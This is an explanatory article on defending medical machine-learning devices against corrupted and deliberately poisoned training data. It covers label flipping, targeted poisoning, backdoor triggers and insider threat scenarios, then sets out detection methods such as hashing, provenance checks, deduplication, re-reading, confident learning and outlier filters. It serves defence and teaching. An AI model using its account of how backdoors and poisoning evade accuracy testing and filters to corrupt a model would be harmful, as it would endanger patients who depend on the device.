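# Data sanitisation and design review as safeguards against corrupted training data in medical AI devices

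## Corrupted training data and the second line of defence

Data sanitisation and design review are two safeguards for medical devices that use machine learning, which is software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In medicine, the examples are patient records, such as X-rays, heart tracings or clinical notes. If some of these records are wrong, the device can give wrong diagnoses even when its code is correct. Data sanitisation means finding suspect training records and correcting, quarantining or removing them before the final training run. A design review is a planned, documented examination of one stage of the device's design. Medical device quality rules require it, and its outcome determines whether work may proceed.

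The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,016 medical AI devices by December 2024, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025). About three quarters of them work on radiological images.

### How records become diagnoses

In a fictional example, a manufacturer trains software to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It uses 100,000 images, 5,000 from each of 20 hospitals. Each image has a label, "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", that either a radiologist assigned or a program extracted from the radiologist's written report. The manufacturer does not know that 250 of the images have been altered.

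The model inside the software is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an image into a score p between 0 and 1, which can be read as the estimated probability that the lung has collapsed. For each training image, the training program compares p with the label y (1 for collapsed, 0 for not collapsed) and adjusts the parameters slightly to move p towards y. The push on the score is usually proportional to the gap between p and y. After several passes through the images, the scores agree with most of the labels, and the manufacturer freezes the parameters.

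Training adjusts the model to match the label, whatever the true state of the patient's lung. Suppose the model already scores a true collapsed lung at 0.9. A correct label (y = 1) pulls the score up with a force of 0.1, while a wrong label (y = 0) pulls it down with a force of 0.9, nine times as hard. Correct records of similar cases usually outnumber the wrong one, which protects the model. If 250 wrong labels are scattered over 100,000 images, only 0.25% of the images are mislabelled, and the clean ones will mostly outweigh them. The same 250 can do far more damage if they are concentrated in one kind of case. If the collection holds only 500 images of collapsed lungs in newborns, and all 250 wrong labels fall on those, half of the model's examples of that condition are mislabelled.

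Ordinary accuracy testing may not reveal the problem. Manufacturers keep some records out of training and measure how often the model agrees with those records' labels. But records from the same 20 hospitals are likely to carry the same faults, so the model scores well for repeating them. Even if every test label were correct, a complete failure on those newborns could lower overall accuracy by no more than half a percentage point, because they would make up about 0.5% of the test set.

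### Accidental corruption and data poisoning

Corrupted training data means records whose content or labels are wrong in a way that harms the model. The corruption can be accidental, as when a radiologist clicks the wrong box, a program that extracts labels from reports misses the word "no", or a transfer script attaches one patient's report to another patient's image. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how the trained model behaves.

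Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, sort poisoning by what the attacker wants to achieve:

- *Indiscriminate* poisoning lowers overall accuracy. The lung software would become a generally poor reader of chest X-rays.
- *Targeted* poisoning causes errors on chosen cases. The software would miss collapsed lungs in newborns, say, and read everybody else's X-rays as well as before.
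- *Backdoor* poisoning ties the error to a particular feature of the input, the trigger. The software would read all patients' images correctly until one contained the trigger, perhaps a certain mark in a corner, and would then report a healthy lung.

Security specialists call a general loss of function a violation of availability, and they call unnoticed harm during normal operation a violation of integrity. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used "availability poisoning" as a heading in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks. It also listed model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model directly and needs no false records. A manufacturer can detect a large drop in overall accuracy with any competent test, but targeted and backdoor poisoning need not cause such a drop.

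A labelling error and an attack can leave the same record in a dataset. *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models* (Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates 17 kinds of poisoning on a public breast cancer dataset, in which each row holds measurements of tumour cells and a label, 1 for malignant or 0 for benign. The simplest kind, label flipping, changes a 1 to a 0 on a row with malignant features. A tired pathologist or a slip in a spreadsheet can produce the same row. The paper's example of targeted poisoning flips the labels of cancers with rare cell features, and experts would probably err most often on rare cancers too. In other examples, the measurements change slightly but stay plausible, and a difference between two laboratories' equipment might explain the changes just as well.

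The record itself can't show whether a false label was deliberate, so the manufacturer has to check who entered the record, when, and whether the hospital's original differs. Intent hardly matters for cleaning the training set, since a false label harms patients in the same way whoever wrote it, but it matters a good deal for what the manufacturer does next. If the extraction program misread a word in a report, the manufacturer should repair the program and recheck everything it labelled. A deliberate change casts doubt on every record that the same person handled, including the ones that look fine.

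### Three lines of defence

The first line of defence keeps corrupted data out through measures such as access control, supplier selection and secure transfer. For the lung software, the manufacturer would carefully choose its 20 hospitals, restrict who can change an image or a label, and protect the files during transfer.

The second line of defence starts once the manufacturer has accepted the data and ends when it releases the device. It includes data sanitisation and model inspection, which tests the trained model for signs of corruption without relying on its average accuracy. It also includes design review, because that requires people to examine the results before the project moves on.

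The third line of defence is monitoring after release, in which the manufacturer and the hospitals compare the device's output with the patients' actual conditions. Fixing a false label found at the second line takes the manufacturer some labour and perhaps a new training run, but if the fault is found only through monitoring, the software may already have missed collapsed lungs.

The lines of defence against corrupted data can be confused with those in the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model of corporate governance, which are groups of people rather than stages in time. In that model, the first line is the managers and staff who run the business and own its risks, the second is the risk and compliance specialists who support and challenge them, and the third is the internal auditors who give independent assurance. An engineer who screens X-rays for wrong labels would normally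 belong to the first line in the auditors' model while working on the second line of defence against corrupted data.

"Sanitisation" also has other established uses. When an IT department sanitises a disk, it erases the contents so that nobody can recover them. Some people also use the word for removing names, birth dates and other identifiers from patient records. Neither process finds or corrects false labels, and an X-ray without identifiers can still carry the wrong diagnosis. Removing identifiers can even make errors harder to correct, if the manufacturer then has no way to ask a hospital to check the original.

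### Who could tamper with the data

A manufacturer with good access control still needs a second line of defence, partly because people authorised to handle training data can corrupt it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) combines findings from 41 security studies with an analysis of how hospitals collect data, and focuses mainly on attacks by insiders with routine access. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document visits in electronic health records, data analysts and research coordinators all handle training data as part of their jobs. The assumed attacker knows roughly what kind of model will use the data, but cannot touch the model's code, the training computers or the deployed software. The motives considered include harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging an institution,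 undermining a competitor and personal gain.

Access control is weak against a technician who enters false data, because the job requires access to the records. Permissions can limit how many records one technician can change, and logs can show afterwards who changed them, but neither shows which entries are false when an authorised person makes both true and false ones.

Abtahi and colleagues turned this threat model into eight scenarios, some of which go beyond the routine insider. The table gives their estimates of the time to detection and their confidence in each scenario.

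| Scenario | System affected | Assumed attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Software that detects pneumonia on X-rays | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| A2 | Language model that supports clinical decisions | Insider with access to the feedback used in training | 6–12 months | Medium |
| A3 | Program that schedules operating rooms | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
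| B1 | Pathology model that several sites train jointly | One compromised institution | Over 1 year | Medium |
| B2 | AI scribe that writes up patient visits, and every model trained on its notes | Coordinated group of false patients | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| C1 | Software that helps allocate donor organs | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| C2 | Software that helps ration intensive care in a crisis | Insider with access to past crisis records | Over 1 year | Low |
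| D1 | Commercial model on which many institutions build | State-backed group, insider at the vendor, or competitor | Over 1 year | Medium |

Scenario A1 most closely resembles the lung software. Its pneumonia detector misses disease in particular demographic groups after an insider adds 250 to 300 false images to a collection of a million. Hospitals might attribute the pattern to known disparities in care and not investigate further. In scenario B2, fake patients attend real appointments and give invented histories, which the AI scribe records accurately. Checking the training record against the medical record would reveal no discrepancy, because the medical record is also false. In D1, the corruption happens at a supplier, so a manufacturer could screen every record it owns and still end up with a faulty device.

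The eight scenarios are projections. Abtahi and colleagues state that none describes a documented incident, and Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview with Abtahi, repeats that the paper does not claim health care is under attack. No scenario is rated "high" in the confidence column, a rating Abtahi and colleagues reserved for scenarios with direct support from studies relevant to health care.

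The detection times are expert judgements, not based on any observed case, and they vary within the paper. The delay is commonly 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in the results section, and assumed to be 12 to 24 months in the list of limitations. These figures are a reasonable basis for planning for slow monitoring, but they are too weak to calculate how many patients a poisoned device would harm.

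The success rates have a firmer basis because they come from laboratory experiments, though many of those experiments had nothing to do with medicine. For the type of neural network that radiology software commonly uses, Abtahi and colleagues report that poisoning produced the attacker's intended error on 70% to 95% of inputs with the trigger. They list the application as medical imaging, but the experiments behind the figure mostly used photographs of everyday objects from variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, along with some medical images. Similarly, the 60% to 80% range they list under clinical documentation and diagnosis comes from standard text datasets. The experiments are strong evidence that models of these types can absorb a backdoor, in some settings from a few hundred records, but much weaker evidence of the success rate to expect for a collapsed-lung detector trained on images from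 20 hospitals.

### Evidence of real incidents

Poisoning has happened outside medicine. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted wrongly labelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. None of the real cases they name involves a medical device. Such lists need care because authors do not always separate poisoning from other attacks. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, include a 3D-printed turtle that an image recognition system mistook for a rifle, but in that case researchers manipulated the object shown to a finished model, not the model's training data.

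Searches of the open web, the medical literature, preprints and the news up to October 2026 found no confirmed case of poisoned training data in a marketed medical device. The searches did not cover AI incident databases or FDA notices, so they could have missed a case that appears only there.

Recall statistics cannot settle how reassuring these safeguards are. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 US recalls of AI devices by root cause. Software design accounted for 68 (42%), and firms were still investigating another 37 (23%). The FDA's list of causes has no entry for corrupted training data or for tampering with training data. Several entries mention "labeling", but they concern the product's labels and instructions. A recall over poisoned X-rays would probably appear under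 software design or stay under investigation. The manufacturer also does most of the analysis, so the recorded cause depends on how thoroughly it investigated.

Other counts of recalls describe mostly ordinary faults. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024. The most common problems with those devices involved how people used them, how the software operated and unexpected output. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, attributes 75% of 113 recalls to software issues, with examples such as wrong medication doses and scans that went missing or reached several patients. A hospital notices a missing scan the same day, but a collapsed lung that the software overlooked looks like any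 other missed finding until somebody sees a pattern across many patients.

Reports of adverse events contain even less information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports that reached the FDA between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Every report omitted the place of the event, 32% omitted the date, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Babic and colleagues often could not tell whether the device had caused the event, let alone whether its machine-learning component had. Tracing an error further back, to altered training records, would require information that the reports do not contain.

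It is also unclear whether many manufacturers have looked for poisoning. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA before marketing. For over 65% of the devices, they found either no information on how the manufacturer had assessed security risks or a method they judged inadequate. The true share of devices without an adequate assessment may be lower, because a public summary can omit work the manufacturer did. Still, the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning has not occurred, and it gives no basis for estimating how often it does. A second line of defence is justified even without such an estimate, because the same checks are also needed for accidental errors.

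## Checking records against their sources and labels

A false record often looks normal until somebody compares it with something outside the training set, such as the hospital's original file, the patient's other records or a clinician's fresh reading of the image. The manufacturer of the lung software would first run automated comparisons on all 100,000 X-rays, then have clinicians review only the images that need human judgement.

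### Hashes and provenance

The first step is to check that each file is still the one the hospital sent, using a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. The hospital computes the hash when it exports an X-ray and sends it to the manufacturer separately from the image. The manufacturer recomputes the hash on arrival and again before each training run. If the codes differ, the file has changed since export.

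The hash has to cover the label as well as the image, because changing a label from "collapsed lung" to "no collapsed lung" does not alter the image. A person who can edit both the images and the list of hashes can replace an image and its hash together, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the list or sign it digitally.

Manufacturers also change files for good reasons, such as removing names, converting formats and shrinking images, but each change breaks the match with the hospital's hash. Manufacturers therefore record the hash before and after every step, along with the program that made the change. These entries make up the record's provenance, meaning its documented origin and every later change.

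A matching hash is no evidence that the original record was correct. If a technician altered the 250 X-rays before the export, the hospital hashed the altered versions, and every later check will pass. Checks will also pass for the invented histories in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario of fake patients. If a supplier does not share its data, the manufacturer cannot hash it.

### The hospital's archive and the image metadata

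Next, a program looks in the hospital's own systems for the original image and radiologist's report behind each training record, and checks that the patient code, examination date and diagnosis match. This would catch a transfer script that attached one patient's report to another patient's image.

Dates need particular care because a label can come from a later hospital stay than the image. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) audited the labels of 29,083 chest X-rays from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records from Boston, where the labels came from diagnosis codes. The audit compared each label with the diagnoses from the same hospital stay as the X-ray. It counted the positive labels that those diagnoses did not support, and how many of these came from a later stay. If a patient had an X-ray in March and caught pneumonia in October, a pneumonia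 label on the March image trains the model to find disease in a lung that may have been healthy.

Reconciling training records with the image archive is only as reliable as the archive. In Abtahi and colleagues' pneumonia scenario, the insider has access to that archive, so the training record and the "original" would match. Checking against a second system that the same person cannot edit is more reliable. For a collapsed lung, that might be the surgical record of a chest drain.

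Image metadata allow another simple check. Medical images usually come in the DICOM format, which stores information about the patient, the examination and the scanner alongside the picture. A program can test, for example, whether the examination date falls after the patient's birth, or whether a file tagged as a chest image shows a chest.

These fields are wrong more often than one might expect, partly because hospital staff type many of them by hand. Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, had two radiologists review the tags. The radiologists corrected the body part on 3.9% of 297,846 images at one institution and 12.8% of 91,490 at another, and the projection (the direction of the beam through the chest) on 3.3% of 87,510 chest X-rays.

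The team then trained a program to recognise body parts, and it classified 98.5% of the second institution's images correctly. At that rate, it would misclassify about 1,500 in a similar mix of 100,000 images, so a person has to review the images it flags. Metadata checks are mainly useful against accidents, because someone who flips a label or alters a patch of pixels can leave the fields being checked intact.

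### Duplicates and shared patients

Identical files have identical hashes, so a program can find exact copies in minutes. Copies with different labels reveal a problem before any clinician has looked at the image. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, compared hashes across 5,318 photographs of the back of the eye from two hospitals in Bangladesh. They found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis. These groups contained 942 images, or 17.7% of the collection.

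Some of those conflicts may come from incomplete labels rather than false ones, since a short-sighted patient can also have glaucoma. But a photograph labelled both "glaucoma" and "healthy" has at least one false label. Sourav and colleagues could not tell which label was right, so they removed every copy. A manufacturer with good provenance records could instead ask the hospital which label is correct.

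Near duplicates are harder to find because cropping, mirroring, brightening or saving a copy at a lower resolution gives the file a new hash. *LENS-GRF* (2026), a study of acne photographs, notes that different hashes in its own audit do not rule out recropped copies or repeated patients. Programs therefore look for similar images. Some compare perceptual hashes, which are codes designed to stay nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly. Others use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists.

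The number of duplicates a program finds depends heavily on which changes to an image it allows for. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* audited a public collection of brain tumour scans described as containing no duplicates. In the first search, 757 of the 1,600 test images (47%) had a duplicate in the training set or belonged to the same group of duplicates as a training image. When the search also covered mirrored and rotated copies, the number rose to 1,269 (79%). One group held 83 processed copies of a single slice.

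Embeddings detected near duplicates among skin photographs much better than perceptual hashes did. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) tested both on Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of 16,577 images from online dermatology atlases. They classed 21% of the images as near duplicates. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true duplicate pair above a pair that only looks similar, where 0.5 is chance. Perceptual hashing scored about 0.50 and the best embedding method scored 0.92.

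Duplicates matter most when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. If both carry the same false label, a model that repeats the error is scored as correct. Splitting one patient's images between the two sets causes a related problem, because the model can recognise the patient's anatomy or the scanner's noise without learning the disease. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites an experiment on brain scans by Yagis and colleagues. Their model reached 94% accuracy when they split the scans slice by slice, so that one person's slices could fall in both sets, but only 66% when they kept each person's slices in one set.

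Similarity searches are a poor substitute for patient codes. In *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their perceptual-hash search on a separate dataset with known patient identities. It found only 5.8% of the pairs of slices that came from the same patient. The manufacturer should therefore ask each hospital for a code that stands for each patient without naming them, and split the data by that code before training. A patient who visited two of the 20 hospitals may still have two codes.

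Removing duplicates does not always change the score much. Huang and colleagues trained models on two sets of the same size and mix, one screened for near duplicates of the test images and one to which they had deliberately added such duplicates. Accuracy was 96.5% with the screened set and 2.6 percentage points higher with the other. For meningioma, one of the tumour types, the share of cases found rose by 7.5 points. *From benchmark to user* describes a program that finds lesions in photographs of the mouth. Near duplicates of training images made up 259 of its 1,500 test images, yet leaving them out moved the detection score only from 0.771 to 0.772. The program scored just 0.660 on the near duplicates, so they were apparently harder than the other images.

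Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that 641 skin lesions had images in both the training and test sets of DermaMNIST, a popular teaching and research collection. After they moved the images of these lesions into the training set, the accuracy of one standard model rose from 73.5% to 82.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the correction enlarged the training set and changed the test set. On a wholly separate test set, the same type of model reached 67.6%.

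### Re-reading the labels

A record can pass all the checks so far and still have the wrong diagnosis. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) includes a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program that extracted labels from the reports marked the X-ray as pneumonia. Comparing the label with the report would reveal that mistake, but not a finding that the radiologist never wrote down.

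Such omissions can affect nearly every case of a condition. For *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026), radiologists re-read 2,160 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the imaging part of the Boston collection. They found an enlarged heart on 1,080 of them, but the collection's labels were positive for only 14 of those. Of the 1,066 missed cases, 55 had reports that ruled out an enlarged heart and 1,011 had reports that didn't mention one. Doctors in an acute hospital may have had little reason to mention an old, stable enlargement. The study used a selected group of inpatients, so the rate may not hold for the whole collection. Agreement between the labels and the radiologists was better for fluid around the lung, though still modest.

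Those radiologists could see the original reports. In a blinded re-reading, which is a stricter check, the clinician sees neither the existing label nor the report, because a reader who knows the recorded answer tends to favour it. Two clinicians read each image independently, and a third settles their disagreements.

The manufacturer also has to measure how well the readers agree, and raw percentages flatter them when a condition is rare. Suppose each reader reports a collapsed lung on 5% of images. Two such readers who guessed at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

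κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agree on 95% of images and would agree on 90.5% by chance, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues' audit, κ between the released labels and the radiologists was 0.011. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that also works for more than two readers.

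Low agreement makes it hard to say how many labels are wrong. Gröger and colleagues collected 496,377 judgements on Fitzpatrick17k from 933 medical crowd workers, divided among three tasks: spotting off-topic images, near duplicates and label errors. For the label errors, the workers saw each photograph with its diagnosis and answered whether the diagnosis was clearly wrong. By this measure, 32% of the labels were errors. In an earlier check of 504 images from the same collection, which Abhishek and colleagues describe, the figure was 3.4%. The two dermatologists who assessed those images considered only 69% of them clearly diagnostic of the labelled disease.

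The two groups had different expertise and answered different questions, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of the true rate. When three experienced dermatologists checked samples of the crowd's work, they agreed with one another closely on near duplicates (alpha 0.91) but much less on label errors (alpha 0.42). Their majority view matched the crowd's on 67% of the label judgements.

A better reference is what happened to the patient. In HAM10000, the source of DermaMNIST, diagnoses are based on tissue examination, imaging with a specialised microscope, follow-up visits or expert consensus, whereas Fitzpatrick17k took its labels from atlas captions. For a suspected collapsed lung, the manufacturer could look for a CT scan from the same day. But doctors order further tests mainly for patients who already look ill, so there may be no CT scan to reveal a missed collapse, and a scan a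 week later may show a collapse that happened in the meantime.

### How many images to re-read

Clinicians can't re-read 100,000 X-rays twice, so the manufacturer draws a random sample. If 250 of the images have been altered, each draw has a 0.25% chance of hitting one. The chance that a sample of n images includes at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ

The formula counts every altered image in the sample as found, but in practice the reader also has to recognise that something is wrong. If readers recognise only half of the altered images they see, 0.0025 falls to 0.00125.

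| Images re-read | Chance of finding at least one, if readers recognise every alteration | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 53% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 71% |
| 1,200 | 95% | 78% |
| 2,400 | 99.8% | 95% |

The middle column may be realistic for a flipped label on an obvious collapse, but radiologists have no chance of catching a pixel change that none of them can see, however many images they read.

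Even a successful audit finds very little of the corruption. If 250 images in a collection of 100,000 have been altered, a sample of 1,200 contains three of them on average, which leaves about 247 in the collection. If 3% of the other labels are wrong by accident, the sample also contains about 36 ordinary mistakes, and the readings don't distinguish these from the altered images. The manufacturer has to trace the provenance of every wrong record and check whether several came from the same person, program or hospital. If 300 readings reveal no error, the collection could still plausibly contain 1,000 wrong labels, because a sample of that size would miss a 1% error rate about 5% of the time.

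Sampling within groups helps when the corruption is concentrated in particular groups. Suppose the collection has 2,000 X-rays of newborns and all 250 false labels are among them. One in eight newborn X-rays is mislabelled, so 23 random readings from that group have a 95% chance of including at least one false label. The manufacturer does not know in advance which group to suspect, so it would set a minimum number of readings for each age group, hospital and source of labels.

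### Confident learning

Random sampling spends most of the readers' time on correct labels. Confident learning tries to direct them to the doubtful ones by using a model's own predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the method, which works as follows for the lung software:

1. Divide the images into four parts. Train a model on three parts and let it score the fourth, then rotate until every image has a score from a model that did not train on it. These are the out-of-sample predictions.
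2. Calculate a threshold for each label. The threshold for "collapsed" is the average probability of "collapsed" over all images with that label, and likewise for "not collapsed".
3. Assign each image to a probable class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, take the higher probability. If it reaches neither, leave it out of the count.
4. Count how many images have each combination of given label and probable class. Those where the two differ are the suspects.
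5. Rank the suspects by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the other one, with the lowest first.

Separate thresholds keep the method from favouring a class about which the model is always overconfident. Here is a small invented example with eight X-rays:

| Image | Given label | Probability of "collapsed" | Probability of "not collapsed" | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
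| A | Collapsed | 0.95 | 0.05 | Collapsed |
| B | Collapsed | 0.90 | 0.10 | Collapsed |
| C | Collapsed | 0.85 | 0.15 | Collapsed |
| D | Collapsed | 0.10 | 0.90 | **Not collapsed** |
| E | Not collapsed | 0.05 | 0.95 | Not collapsed |
| F | Not collapsed | 0.10 | 0.90 | Not collapsed |
| G | Not collapsed | 0.45 | 0.55 | None |
| H | Not collapsed | 0.80 | 0.20 | **Collapsed** |

The threshold for "collapsed" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, which is 0.70. For "not collapsed" it is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.20, which is 0.65. Images D and H are suspect. D ranks first, at 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, against −0.60 for H. The method also estimates the overall error rate by scaling the counts up to the number of images with each label. One in four "collapsed" labels looks wrong, as does one in three of the "not collapsed" labels that received a probable class, so the estimate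 is about 2.3 errors among the eight images.

Northcutt and colleagues remove the records with suspect labels and train on the rest. For a medical device, it is safer to have a clinician review those records, because a model is also likely to disagree with correct labels on rare or unusual cases. Automatic deletion could remove the records of the newborns the software most needs to learn from.

The mathematical guarantees assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and that the model's probabilities are not too far off. Targeted poisoning breaks the first assumption because the false labels fall on one kind of patient. It also undermines the second because the models in step 1 are trained on those labels. If half of the collapsed lungs in newborns are labelled "not collapsed", the models may well score such images near 0.5. An image with that score would reach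 neither threshold in the table and would drop out of the count, like G.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) shows this weakness of confident learning on a collection of scanned documents. The method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the test labels were wrong, while human reviewers found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of the pages. It located only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the mistakes that occurred consistently. The human review took seven people about two years.

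In the most direct test on medical images, Gröger and colleagues found that confident learning ranked the label errors in Fitzpatrick17k no better than chance, with a score of 0.48. The best method they tried scored 0.58. At most 35% of any method's top 100 suspects were real errors, compared with the 32% expected from a random draw. Fitzpatrick17k is unusually hard because it covers 114 diseases and its reference labels are disputed. Confident learning may work better on a two-class problem with 100,000 images, but the manufacturer should test this on its own data by planting known false labels and counting how many the method finds.

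### What changes after the labels are corrected

Cleaner labels do not guarantee a better model. Northcutt and colleagues reported a moderate gain in accuracy after cleaning ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, cite studies in which fixing well-defined errors before training did not necessarily improve accuracy. Correct records may already have outweighed the scattered mistakes, as they would in the lung software.

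There is little medical evidence on whether correcting labels improves a model. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues trained a model on radiologists' labels for enlarged hearts, and it ranked a random positive image above a random negative one 85% of the time. They could not train a comparable model on the original labels, because those labels contained almost no positive cases.

Another risk comes from correcting the test set with the same tool as the training set. *Optimizing CNN-Based Diagnosis of Knee Osteoarthritis* used Cleanlab, software that implements confident learning, to relabel X-rays in the training, validation and test sets. A higher score afterwards may only mean that the new model's predictions match those of the model used for relabelling. The manufacturer can avoid this by having clinicians finalise the test labels first, without seeing any model's output, and then using that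 test set to score both the model trained on the original data and the one trained on the corrected data.

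## Statistical filters for suspicious records

Statistical filters flag records that look unusual compared with the rest of the training set or that have an unusual effect on training. They don't need access to the hospital's archive, as checking an X-ray against it would, or a clinician's time, as a fresh reading would. They can run on all 100,000 X-rays before anyone opens an image.

### Score, threshold, removal and retraining

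Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the procedure that most of these filters share:

1. Estimate what a normal record looks like, for example by averaging all records with the same label.
2. Give each record a score for how far it departs from normal.
3. Set a threshold for each label and remove the records that score above it.
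4. Train the final model on the records that remain.

The threshold is usually set to discard a fixed share of each label, such as the top 5%. For the lung software, that would mean discarding 5,000 images to catch 250, so at least 4,750 of them would be clean. As with confident learning, sending the flagged images to a clinician is safer than deleting them.

The scores only work on numbers. For an email, these can be word counts. Raw pixels are a poor choice for an X-ray, because two images of healthy lungs can differ in thousands of pixels if one patient stood slightly to the left. The manufacturer would normally use the image's embedding from a neural network instead.

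### Five outlier scores

Koh and colleagues define five scores. In the formulas below, x is the record's list of numbers, c is the centre (the average) of all records with the same label as x, and c₁ and c₀ are the centres of the records labelled "collapsed" and "not collapsed". ‖ ‖ means straight-line length.

The simplest score is the distance to the class centre:

s = ‖x − c‖

A foot X-ray misfiled among chest X-rays would probably score high, but so would a correct image of a patient with unusual anatomy, because the formula weights every direction of difference equally.

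The second score counts only differences along the line that joins the two centres:

s = |(c₁ − c₀) · (x − c)|

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Differences along this line make an image look more or less like a collapsed lung, so the score mainly measures differences that matter for the diagnosis.

The third score is the training loss, which measures how badly a model trained on the whole unfiltered set fits the record. For the lung software, it would usually be

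s = −ln(probability the model gives to the recorded label)

An image labelled "collapsed" has a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Unlike in confident learning, the model has already trained on the record it scores. A large network can memorise a wrong label, which makes the loss small and hides the error.

The fourth score assumes that clean records vary in only a few main directions:

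s = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

V holds the k main directions of the data, found by singular value decomposition. VVᵀx is the part of the record x that can be reproduced from those directions, and the score is the length of the remainder. If the only main direction is (0.8, 0.6), the point (8, 6) scores 0 because it lies on the line through the origin in that direction, while the point (5, 10) scores 5, its distance from the line. Koh and colleagues kept just enough directions to reproduce about 95% of the data, measured by squared length.

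The fifth score is the distance from a record to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5 in the experiments. It is useful for finding isolated anomalies, such as a single foot X-ray among chest X-rays, which has no close neighbours. If a transfer script accidentally adds a whole folder of foot X-rays, however, they are close to one another and the score can miss them.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding reduces each X-ray to two numbers, and the training set contains ten images. Image E shows a healthy lung mislabelled as "collapsed". Image J shows a correctly labelled healthy lung from a patient with rare anatomy.

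| Image | Recorded label | Position | Distance to class centre | Score along the line between centres | Distance to 2nd nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Collapsed | (6, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| B | Collapsed | (7, 3) | 1.4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| C | Collapsed | (8, 2) | 2 | 8 | 1.4 |
| D | Collapsed | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| E | Collapsed | (2, 2) | **4** | **16** | 1.4 |
| F | Not collapsed | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 4 | 1.4 |
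| G | Not collapsed | (3, 1) | 1.4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| H | Not collapsed | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| I | Not collapsed | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| J | Not collapsed | (2, 6) | **4** | 0 | **4** |

The centre of the "collapsed" images is the average of A to E, (6, 2). E is √((2 − 6)² + (2 − 2)²) = 4 away from it. The centre of the other label is (2, 2), and J is also 4 away from that centre, so the first score does not separate the wrong label (E) from the rare patient (J).

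The second score can. The line between the centres is horizontal and 4 units long, so the score is 4 times a record's horizontal distance from its centre. E scores 16 and J scores 0. But a threshold that removes the highest-scoring record from each label would still discard F or G from the "not collapsed" group, although nothing is wrong with either.

The neighbour score flags J but misses E, because the formula does not include the label and E sits in the middle of the healthy lungs, where it looks ordinary. The subspace score has the same weakness. The manufacturer can avoid this by calculating both scores separately for each label's records.

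E also shifts the centre that the filter measures it against. Without E, the centre of the "collapsed" images would be (7, 2), and E would be 5 away instead of 4. One remedy is to calculate the centres from a small set of records that clinicians have already verified.

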